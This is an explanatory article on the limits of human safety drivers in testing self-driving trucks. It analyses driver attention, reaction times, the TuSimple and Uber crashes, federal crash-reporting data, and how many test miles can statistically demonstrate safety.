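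Engineers also have fewer caught failures to study when the software improves. With the poor software, they get 999 for each failure that gets past the driver, and with the better software they get nine. Supervised testing would produce the same crash record for both, but the improvement matters a great deal once the company removes the driver. Over 100,000 miles without a supervisor, the poor software would fail dangerously 1,000 times and the better software 10 times.

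Koopman illustrates how trust builds up with a car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every sign, but if it stops at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth.

People also learn to trust each of a system's abilities separately. A safety driver whose truck often misjudges merging cars will watch closely at every entry ramp, but may pay little attention to lane keeping if the truck has done it perfectly for months. A single figure for the share of failures caught would therefore hide a lot of variation. The driver will probably catch most of the failures that the company already knows about, and miss more of the kind nobody has seen before, which public road testing is mainly meant to find.

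Attention may not fall as fast as it does in the table. Truckers who drive by hand also go weeks without an emergency, and most of them still brake when one comes. Safety drivers also make many routine and unnecessary takeovers, which keep them in practice. But a trucker who is steering has to keep watching the road to stay in the lane, while a safety driver doesn't because the truck steers itself.

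Researchers can't easily test how well people catch rare failures. If a system fails once every 10,000 miles, a driver at 65 mph would see one failure in about 154 hours, so researchers would have to watch each driver for several weeks to record a single reaction. Laboratory studies instead present many failures in an hour or two, which probably keeps people more alert than a highway test does.

If Koopman's argument is right, a company should supervise its trucks more carefully as the software goes from poor to fairly good. Aurora instead reduces supervision by sending out strong release candidates with no co-pilot. That policy makes sense if the software has already passed the dangerous middle range, but a company can't establish this from falling takeover counts alone, because the counts also fall when drivers miss more errors. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Assessing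 Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the trend in disengagements can help a company plan its testing but is not a sound basis for a safety claim.

### Failures too fast to catch

Even a perfectly attentive driver can't catch everything. A trailer is about 2.6 m wide and an American highway lane about 3.7 m, so a centered truck has about 0.55 m on each side. A truck traveling at speed *v* with a heading error of *θ* moves sideways at *v* sin *θ*. The table shows the effect at 29 m/s (65 mph), including where the truck will be after 0.81 seconds, the average time truckers on the German test track took to begin reacting.

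| Heading error | Sideways speed | Time to reach the line | Position after 0.81 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 1.52 m/s | 0.36 s | 0.68 m over the line |
| 1° | 0.51 m/s | 1.1 s | 0.14 m inside the line |
| 0.3° | 0.15 m/s | 3.6 s | 0.43 m inside the line |

At 3°, the truck is well into the next lane before the driver has done anything. At 1°, it has not yet reached the line, but it probably will, because the driver still has to turn the wheel and the truck has to respond. At 0.3°, an attentive driver has plenty of time.

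The first row gives the driver slightly too little time because it assumes the truck turns 3° instantly, which a loaded truck can't do. If a sudden steering fault instead accelerates the truck sideways at 2 m/s², it reaches the line about 0.74 seconds after the swerve begins, with a heading error of almost 3°. The average trucker would still react slightly too late to keep the truck from crossing the line, which could injure someone if there is a car in the next lane.

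Koopman says that even professional drivers struggle to correct sudden, dramatic misbehavior, and he regards such misbehavior as a design defect that nobody should blame on the supervisor. Engineers can make some of these failures develop more slowly by limiting how quickly the ADS may turn the wheel. Aurora's safety case for supervised testing includes claims about how controllable the truck is, and a company could support such a claim with a steering limit.

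Many failures develop slowly. The driver in the barrel example had just over six seconds, and the weaving that embarrassed Jenkins went on for miles. But a slow failure can be hard to notice because often the truck is just failing to react. Until the ADS would normally begin to brake, a truck that has missed a stationary queue of traffic behaves exactly like one that has detected it.

The driver therefore has to react between the point where the ADS normally starts braking and the last point where braking can still stop the truck in time. A truck that can brake at 4.3 m/s² needs 98 m to stop from 29 m/s. If the ADS usually brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it starts braking 210 m from the queue, and a driver who notices that it hasn't started has 3.9 seconds to react. If the ADS usually waits until 150 m, the driver has only 1.8 seconds. Most of the truckers in the experiment would presumably have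 reacted in time, but a driver who took the full 2.4 seconds would have hit the queue.

An ADS that brakes late can be safe when it works and still be very hard to supervise. A safety driver who doesn't want to depend on such a small margin has to brake before the ADS normally would, and engineers then can't interpret the takeover without a simulation.

### Standards and training

Several bodies have written guidance on choosing and preparing safety drivers. SAE International's J3018 covers on-road testing of prototype automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, has a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. Britain's standards body, BSI, has published PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators in trials. Aurora lists J3018 and the AVSC's best practices among the standards that apply to self-driving technology. The documents are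 sensible, but following them does not by itself show that a crew catches more failures.

Kodiak requires at least three years of commercial driving and a clean safety record, and hires only a small percentage of the people who qualify, according to Espinosa. Aurora checks applicants' driving and criminal histories, tests their driving, and trains them in the classroom and on a closed course. A good driving record is some evidence of skill and care, but it doesn't show that a person can monitor a self-driving truck for hours.

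There is better evidence that practice helps. Lotz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had practiced responding to takeover requests performed better when one came. This practice helps most when the driver already knows that something is wrong, and probably helps less if the driver's attention has wandered.

A second crew member, the system operator, could help the safety driver notice failures. If the driver misses 10% of failures and the operator gives a useful warning in half of those cases, the crew misses 5%. The benefit would be smaller if the same quiet stretch of highway made both of them inattentive, and the operator's warning would come too late if the truck swerved suddenly. No company seems to have published a comparison of the failures that one-person and two-person crews miss.

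### Cameras and fatigue programs

Kodiak and Aurora both use driver-monitoring systems. Kodiak's interior cameras and software alert a driver who seems drowsy or distracted, and the company immediately fires anyone who touches a cell phone while driving. Aurora bans pilots from using phones and smartwatches while the truck is moving. These measures address the most obvious kind of inattention, looking away from the road, as Uber's operator did before the fatal crash in 2018.

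Driver-monitoring systems typically track the driver's head position, blinking, gaze and the proportion of time the eyes are closed. They can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* describes an experimental system that focuses on whether the driver is attending to important objects near the vehicle. This is closer to what a company needs to know, but the system doesn't detect fatigue or drowsiness.

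Koopman adds that people have fooled cameras by wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the steering wheel. Professional drivers have less reason to try because they could lose their jobs. He also wants the automation to drive more cautiously if the driver doesn't respond to an alert, and eventually to stop somewhere safe. In a truck with a system operator aboard, the operator can also speak to the driver.

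To limit fatigue, federal hours-of-service rules allow most freight drivers no more than 11 hours of driving in a shift, and Aurora's pilots follow these rules. But the rules were written for people who drive, and a person supervising an ADS may lose concentration long before the eleventh hour. Aurora encourages its operators to stop earlier if they think they should, particularly at night or on roads with many pedestrians and cyclists. Operators may see little reason to stop early on an empty interstate by day, but boredom could be a bigger problem there.

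Aurora acknowledges that such limits are "one-size-fits-all" and don't account for how well a person slept or how monotonous the route is. It therefore also has a Fatigue Risk Management Program, which collects data on fatigue and adds several layers of protection. The program depends on drivers honestly reporting when they are tired. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for Waymo's test drivers that also combines prevention, monitoring and mitigation.

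These programs address a cause of crashes and probably do some good. But Aurora has not published results, such as how often its monitoring system detected drowsy pilots before and after the program began. Espinosa acknowledges that Kodiak will need new ways to keep its crews engaged as its trucks require less intervention.

### Testing the safety driver

*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a commentary, suggests measuring how often safety drivers miss a problem, on the road or in a simulator. A company could do this by injecting faults. On a closed track, for instance, an instructor could make the truck drift slowly toward the line or fail to slow for a dummy vehicle, and record whether the driver caught it and how quickly. The exercise would also train the driver.

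Measuring how reliably drivers catch faults takes many injected faults. If drivers catch 29 in a row, the company can be about 95% confident that they catch more than 90% of faults like those. For the same confidence that they catch more than 99%, it needs about 300 catches in a row.

Injecting faults also changes how well drivers monitor the truck, which is what the company wants to measure. Drivers who face a fault every half hour will stay alert and do well, like the truckers in Germany. To learn how they perform when failures come once in 10,000 miles, the company would have to inject faults about that rarely, and 300 of them would take 3 million miles. Even the 29 faults would take 290,000 miles. A large fleet could drive that far on highways, but injecting faults there would put other motorists at risk.

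A long simulator session is a reasonable compromise. The driver could supervise an uneventful night run for several hours without knowing whether a fault would occur, and in many sessions none would. Because the driver would know that a mistake could not hurt anyone, the result would only estimate how the same person performs on the road.

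## What crashes with safety drivers aboard have shown

In an experiment, researchers choose the fault and its timing. They have no such control over crashes on public roads, but investigators or journalists can sometimes find out what the software, the crew and the managers did before a crash. Two crashes in Arizona are particularly informative about safety drivers. In 2022, a truck operated by TuSimple hit a concrete barrier, and in 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian.

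### TuSimple's crash in Tucson

On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck was traveling at 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson with a safety driver and a test engineer aboard. The ADS had disengaged a few minutes earlier, and the crew tried to switch it back on. The truck swerved left, crossed the next lane and the shoulder, and hit the barrier. The driver steered against the turn but could not stop the truck in time.

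The crash injured nobody, and the truck's only damage was a scuffed tire and a broken radar unit. But it could easily have been much worse. The Arizona Daily Star describes a video, apparently of the crash, in which the truck narrowly misses a smaller truck.

According to an internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the ADS before engaging it, and the ADS then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. The system should have erased that command but had not. At 65 mph, a truck covers about 2.7 miles in that time, so the command was probably meant for a stretch of road far behind the truck.

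TuSimple instead emphasized the crew's mistake in its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It said that the computer had not been initialized, that the crew should not have tried to engage the ADS, and that the crash was therefore "a result of human error". But the same report says that the uninitialized control unit turned the steering left, toward the barrier, so by the company's own account both the crew and the control unit contributed to the crash.

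Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash:

- The crew should not have been able to engage an ADS that wasn't working properly.
- The truck should not have responded to a command even a couple of hundredths of a second old. (At 65 mph, it travels about two feet in that time.)
- The ADS should never have been able to turn the truck so sharply at that speed.

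The limit on steering is the most general of these, because it would protect even against bad commands nobody has thought of yet. It would also have given the driver more time to react.

### What "human error" leaves out

Koopman, one of those researchers, called the company's explanation a "moral crumple zone" in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022). The phrase compares a human operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the rest, because the operator takes the blame for a failure that was largely the system's. Koopman thought the safety driver had reacted as quickly as anyone could realistically hope.

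If the crew had followed the procedure, the truck would presumably have stayed in its lane. But people who engage a system many times a day will sometimes skip a step. Koopman asked whether TuSimple had a two-person checklist for engaging the ADS and, if so, why the crew hadn't followed it. A second crew member adds little protection if both people make the same mistake. With a checklist, one of them could confirm that the computer was ready before the other engaged the system.

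TuSimple grounded its fleet after the crash and changed the software so that nobody could engage the ADS unless it was fully functional. The fix was sensible, though a former engineer told The Wall Street Journal that it was long overdue. It also undercuts the company's explanation, since a sound design would hardly have needed a change to prevent the crash. Koopman called the fix a "technical band-aid" for one kind of failure. He wanted to know how the company would get crews to follow procedures more reliably and manage the risk when they didn't.

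In August 2022, TuSimple's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, called the crash "an incident with a correctable flaw" but still insisted that human error had caused it, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. The company later acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible, FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports.

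The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, had opened a safety compliance investigation. In March 2023, TuSimple (2023) announced that the agency had closed it without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened an investigation of its own. Closing the investigation did not establish which account of the cause was right. Most of what outsiders know about the old steering command still comes from a leaked document.

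People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that turning the steering wheel did not always switch off TuSimple's ADS, and that managers dismissed safety drivers' complaints about it. TuSimple replied that it "actively solicits and reviews" employees' concerns. Nobody has shown that this fault contributed to the crash. If the drivers were right, though, some takeovers could have failed even when the driver reacted in time, and the company could have learned this from their reports.

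TuSimple's April 2022 crash began as the crew switched the automated driving system back on. Supervised trucks need this far more often than driverless ones, so in that sense supervised testing created some of the danger. But software that keeps an old command and carries it out later might also malfunction when a driverless truck restarts after a stop. TuSimple had already sent a truck 80 miles across Arizona with nobody in the cab in December 2021.

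### Uber's crash in Tempe

The most thoroughly documented failure of a safety driver involved a car rather than a truck. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's ADS was approaching at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

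| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
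| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; ADS plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; ADS recognizes an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | ADS sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator starts to steer |

Each time the ADS changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. Its designers also hadn't built it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

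Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing, and their training included motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers. The company was therefore preparing its operators for a hazard that its software was not designed to anticipate. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but that supervised driving had not led the company to fix the software.

When the ADS finally detected the emergency, it did not brake. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. During that second, the ADS checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator was supposed to take over. But the ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began. If, after the delay, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the ADS would only sound an alert and slow the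 car gradually.

By then, Uber's other limits on braking would have made it hard to avoid Herzberg anyway. The ADS could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have slowed the car by about 8 mph. With the limit that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s² each second, it would have slowed the car by about 16 mph. The car actually slowed by about 4 mph, because it was already preparing for a turn.

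Volvo's emergency braking system might have prevented the crash, but Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Uber had technical reasons for disabling the system, including possible interference between the two sets of radar, but doing so removed a safeguard and made the company rely more heavily on the operator.

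### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

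Unlike the swerve in Tucson, this failure left enough time for a person to respond. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS. "Human error" is a much fairer description here than in the TuSimple crash. But the NTSB also found that Uber's poor oversight, risk assessment and precautions against inattention had contributed. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

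Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to record anything interesting. The company then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. The second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to pay attention. A driver would also be unlikely to stream a television show for a whole shift with a colleague in the next seat.

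The crash doesn't show that a single safety driver is always too few, because Uber switched to one while its software still had serious gaps and did little to replace the second person's oversight. Aurora, by contrast, reserves its pilot-only runs for strong release candidates and uses a driver-monitoring system.

Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they used the video to catch 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine.

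Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of the operator before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Because the company had hardly checked, her clean record was poor evidence that she watched the road.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December with two people back in each car, a limit of four hours per shift for the person at the wheel, and a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when that person looked away for several seconds. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and changed the ADS to keep an object's history when its classification changed.

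In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults that killed her, but weaker evidence of how the software would perform in other crossings, because the engineers already knew exactly what it had to handle in this one.

### A warning five days before

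On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller warned Uber's executives that its testing was dangerous. Miller was operations manager for the company's self-driving trucks, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. He emailed the warning to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and to other executives and lawyers. The news site The Information later published the email and, as Fortune (2018) reports, checked its claims with current and former employees.

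Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents", which he blamed on both the technology and the operators. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* quotes him as saying that in February a car was damaged "nearly every other day". He put the collision rate at one every 15,000 miles, which he considered unacceptable. Smart Cities Dive reported that operators had to take over every one to three miles. If both rates were right, operators took over 5,000 to 15,000 times for every collision.

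He also complained that the company had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk. Any triage system should rank that incident near the top, even if nobody was on the sidewalk at the time. The delay in investigating it suggests that the company was not sorting reports by how dangerous the incidents were, whereas a few slow investigations of less serious incidents might only mean that the staff were busy.

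Miller proposed putting a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also said Uber kept some operators on "even if they repeatedly screwed up", as quoted in Highways Magazine's *Uber exec "warned of safety dangers before fatal crash"* (2018).

The email warrants caution, partly because Miller left Uber that same month and a departing manager may have grievances. His figures are also hard to reconcile with the records Uber gave the NTSB, which list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. That is about two a month, whereas Miller's claim of damage nearly every other day would mean about a dozen in February alone. He may have been counting damage during manual driving or scrapes too small for Uber's list, but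 this is unclear from the accounts.

The NTSB's findings nonetheless support Miller's main complaints. The agency also criticized Uber's oversight of its operators and its decision to remove the second person, and when Uber resumed testing, it made the change Miller had asked for. Five days was not long to reorganize a test program, but the company could have paused testing while it looked into the warning. We can't know whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg, but the executives had received a specific warning and a practical proposal for reducing the risk.

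After the crash, Uber introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee report a safety problem and request a suspension of testing. Aurora has a similar grounding policy. These channels make it easier to send a warning like Miller's, but his had already reached the people who ran the program, and they did not stop the cars.

Uber's crash records would have made the danger look smaller than Miller described. In 33 of the 37 incidents, another vehicle struck the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. Vandals caused two more. In another, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Uber would not have learned from any of these incidents how its software handled a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Operators had presumably been intervening before those encounters became crashes, as they were supposed to.

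### Truck crashes in the federal data

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required developers to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. A company has to report a crash if the ADS was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash caused an injury or enough damage. In a 2026 comment to the agency, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

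Trucks accounted for three of the 145 ADS crashes in the data that NHTSA released in June 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal. One of the three was TuSimple's. The Arizona Daily Star gives a total of 130 reports up to 15 May of that year, so the total depends on the cutoff date or on what one counts.

Three crashes are too few to show what kind of crash is typical for trucks. TuSimple's truck swerved into a barrier by itself, but in the Aurora crash in Texas described earlier, a car veered into the truck. When cars with safety drivers crashed, they were mostly hit from behind, both at Uber and in Waymo's Phoenix study. That pattern may also hold for trucks, but nobody seems to have published a newer breakdown for them.

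Someone could attempt one. NHTSA publishes the individual reports, with the make and model of each vehicle, and by mid-2026 its files ran to 15 May of that year. But several features of the data would make the results hard to interpret:

- Companies do not have to report how many miles they drove or how many vehicles they operated.
- One crash can produce several reports, and the agency cannot always match them.
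- Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash, the software version and whether the vehicle was within its ODD, which are often what an outsider would need to understand the cause.
- The rules changed in June 2025, when NHTSA added a minimum amount of property damage for less serious ADS crashes. A fall in reports after that date could be due to the new threshold.

Companies may also disagree with the agency about which crashes they must report. TuSimple reported the Tucson crash but argued that it did not have to, because the ADS "was not in operation at any point in the 30 seconds" before the truck hit the barrier. Under that interpretation, a company would not have to report a crash in which the computer steered the truck into a barrier if the computer had not started properly. If TuSimple had filed nothing, the federal data would have omitted an especially informative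 truck crash.

A company with no reported crashes may have safe trucks or attentive drivers, or it may have driven very few miles. Embark Technology, another truck developer, said it had not had a crash that it needed to report to federal regulators since its founding in 2016, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Reports ADS, ADAS 12-Month Crash Data*. That record is reassuring, but it can't show how much the software contributed.

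TuSimple made the stronger claim that its safety record was "many times better" than that of ordinary trucks, as quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). As evidence, the company said that large trucks have more than 500,000 crashes a year, while it had been responsible for only one crash in seven years and 7.2 million test miles.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The national figure includes crashes that other motorists caused, while TuSimple counted only the one for which it accepted responsibility. The company also didn't say how many miles ordinary trucks drove, so readers couldn't calculate those trucks' crash rate. And TuSimple's figure measures the ADS together with its safety drivers, who may have prevented other crashes.

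## How much supervised miles can prove about rare crashes

TuSimple's comparison left out how often ordinary trucks crash per mile. NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) reports that 5,218 large trucks were involved in fatal crashes in 2024, over 329.6 billion miles of driving. That is 1.58 for every 100 million miles, or about one every 63 million miles. Test fleets drive much less than that, so most would have no fatal crashes even if their trucks were more dangerous than ordinary ones.

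### The rule of three

Suppose a truck has a probability *r* of a fatal crash in each mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ when *r* is small.

After *n* miles without a fatal crash, engineers want to know how high the fatal crash rate, *r*, could still be. By convention, they rule out any rate that would make the chance of no fatal crashes in those miles less than 5%. Setting that chance, e⁻ʳⁿ, equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

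To show that its trucks have a fatal crash rate no higher than that of ordinary trucks in 2024, a company needs about 190 million miles without a fatal crash. This would take almost eight years if 100 supervised trucks each ran 11 hours a day at an average of 60 mph. Completing the 500,000 test miles that California requires without a fatal crash would show only that the rate is no higher than 600 per 100 million miles, about 380 times the rate for ordinary trucks.

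An ordinary truck would complete 500,000 miles without a fatal crash more than 99% of the time. A truck ten times as dangerous would do so 92% of the time, and one a hundred times as dangerous 45% of the time.

Less serious crashes are more common, so a company needs fewer miles to show that its trucks match ordinary trucks on those crashes. The rates below come from NHTSA's figures for 2024.

| Type of crash | Trucks involved per 100 million miles | Crash-free miles needed to show parity | Crashes expected in 500,000 miles at the ordinary rate |
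|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.58 | 190 million | 0.008 |
| Injury | 37 | 8 million | 0.18 |
| Any reported to police | 166 | 1.8 million | 0.83 |

A company also needs luck to get through 190 million miles without a fatal crash. NHTSA counts every truck involved in a fatal crash, even if another driver hit it. Trucks with the average fatal crash rate would have about three fatal crashes over that distance, and only a 5% chance of having none. Trucks with half that rate would have at most a 22% chance of having none. If one fatal crash happens, the company needs about 300 million miles in total to show that its trucks are as safe as average.

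The benchmark is also imprecise for highway tractor-trailers, because it covers every vehicle over 10,000 pounds except buses and motor homes, and only a quarter of fatal crashes involving large trucks happened on interstates. If human truckers on the interstate have half the average rate, it would take about 380 million miles to show that a self-driving truck matches them.

### The RAND calculation

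In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock did the same kind of calculation for all motor vehicles. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

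That is the minimum. A company whose vehicles really are 20% safer than human drivers would need more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If the vehicles are only 5% safer, the company would need 215 billion miles, because a small difference is much harder to distinguish from chance.

The human benchmark also changes during such a long test. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives a rate of 1.19 for 2024, and Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* gives an early estimate of 1.10 for 2025.

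Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries, and that developers need other methods. They were less pessimistic about crashes of any severity. A developer could show that its vehicles match the human rate of reported crashes by driving only 1.6 million miles without a reported crash.

### What engineers know before the test

The RAND calculation uses only a vehicle's miles. One of the researchers on the Bayesian study by Zhao and colleagues objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. Those precautions give engineers some confidence before the first test mile, and the study calculates how much the miles add to that confidence.

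The engineers first state how confident they are that the vehicle meets an ambitious goal, which in the study's main example is being 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption about the chance that it doesn't. If the claim is that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver, the method assumes that a vehicle that misses the goal is just slightly too dangerous to meet the claim. Such a vehicle would be hard to detect because it would crash about as often as people do.

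If *g* is the goal and *h* the human rate, both in deaths per mile, then driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds that the vehicle meets the goal by e⁽ʰ⁻ᵍ⁾ⁿ. Engineers who start out 90% confident have odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95%, they need odds of 19 to 1, slightly more than double, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If they start with only 10% confidence, the odds have to increase 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

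With the truck benchmark of 1.58 per 100 million miles, the same formula shows that the confident engineers would need about 48 million miles and the doubtful ones 330 million. Driving 500,000 miles would raise confidence among the first group only from 90% to 90.07%, so nearly all of their confidence would have to come from other evidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a truck's safety before road testing can come partly from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. If a backup doesn't rely on machine learning, engineers can verify it with established methods. Simulations and the record of similar systems can also contribute. But being 90% sure that a truck is 100 times safer than a human driver is a very strong claim to make before testing it on the road, and the researchers acknowledge that they need to do more work on how to support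 such beliefs.

A single death would also greatly weaken strong confidence in a vehicle's safety. By the formula, it would raise the requirement in the main example from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the method allows for the possibility that a vehicle that meets the goal is almost perfect, which would make a death strong evidence that the vehicle misses the goal.

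### Why a supervised mile counts for less

These calculations assume that nobody intervenes to prevent crashes. If a safety driver prevents a share *c* of the fatal crashes that the truck would otherwise have had, *n* miles without a fatal crash limit the software's own fatal crash rate only to 3/(*n*(1 − *c*)). If the driver prevents 90% of them, 190 million clean miles provide no more evidence than 19 million clean miles without a safety driver. If the driver prevents 99%, the equivalent falls to 1.9 million. A better safety driver therefore makes testing safer but the clean record less informative, and nobody knows *c*. Engineers can replay takeovers in simulation, but this only lets them estimate some of what would have happened without the driver.

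By the end of January 2026, Aurora had driven more than 4.5 million commercial miles, supervised and driverless combined. Even if none of them included a fatal crash, engineers could conclude only that the fatal crash rate is below about 67 per 100 million miles, some 42 times the ordinary rate. The system also changed over those miles, so even this limit may not hold for the current version. Aurora's latest release added driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind, and the company was moving to a new vision model and about to put its second-generation hardware into service.

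Engineers can carry some evidence over from one version to the next if they have good reason to think the new one is no worse, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, they need another 19 million miles to make the same claim for it. If they are only 80% sure, they need 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because they strongly believed that the old version met the goal, but are less sure that the new one is no worse than the old. Regression tests can help justify being 99% sure, but they cover only the situations that someone has put into them.

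The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged vehicle to a new place. Dallas to Laredo is a different test from Dallas to Houston, even though both routes are mostly interstate.

In 2025, bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas about 40% of the time. Waiting for a storm to pass is sensible, but miles in good weather can't show how a truck drives in bad weather. Suppose rain makes a fatal crash ten times as likely, and 2% of a company's test miles are in rain. If the trucks later drive 10% of their miles in rain, their fatal-crash rate will be about 60% higher than during testing, even with the same software.

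### What the miles can show

Supervised miles are much better for finding frequent failures. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles should turn up about 50 times in 500,000 miles. If a kind of fault never turns up over that distance, the rule of three puts its rate below about one per 167,000 miles, as long as the crew or the automatic checks would have noticed it.

Engineers also count surrogate events, such as hard braking, which are more common than crashes and might predict them. Engineers can estimate the rate of these events in far fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, they need to observe about 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. That takes 8.8 billion miles for deaths at the human rate, but 96,000 miles for hard braking if a truck brakes hard once every 1,000 miles.

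But to estimate the rate of fatal crashes from hard braking, engineers also need to know how often hard braking leads to a fatal crash. A truck that brakes hard every 1,000 miles and matches the ordinary fatal-crash rate has one fatal crash for about every 63,000 hard stops. To show that the ratio is no worse than that, the company would need about 190,000 hard stops without a fatal crash, which would again take about 190 million miles.

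A ratio measured on human drivers might not apply to an ADS. People often brake hard because they noticed something late, whereas software that has discarded its detection of a row of barrels doesn't brake for them at all. Engineers can also lower the rate of hard braking by making the software brake less readily, as Uber did. Nobody can have properly tested the link between hard braking and fatal crashes for self-driving trucks yet, because the trucks have driven too few miles for anyone to measure their fatal-crash rate. A fall in hard braking is therefore only weak evidence that a new release will kill fewer people.

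### A person lying in the lane

Some dangers are so rare that a truck may never encounter them during testing. Aurora sorted the pedestrians its trucks had encountered by posture and position on the road. Most were standing, and few were in the lane. Its trucks had never encountered a person lying in the lane on a public road.

A person lying in the road is hard to detect and very easy to kill, so Aurora had people lie along, across and diagonally in a lane on a test track, and used the recordings to train and test its software. Without these tests, the company would have had no direct evidence of how its sensors responded, however many miles its trucks had driven.

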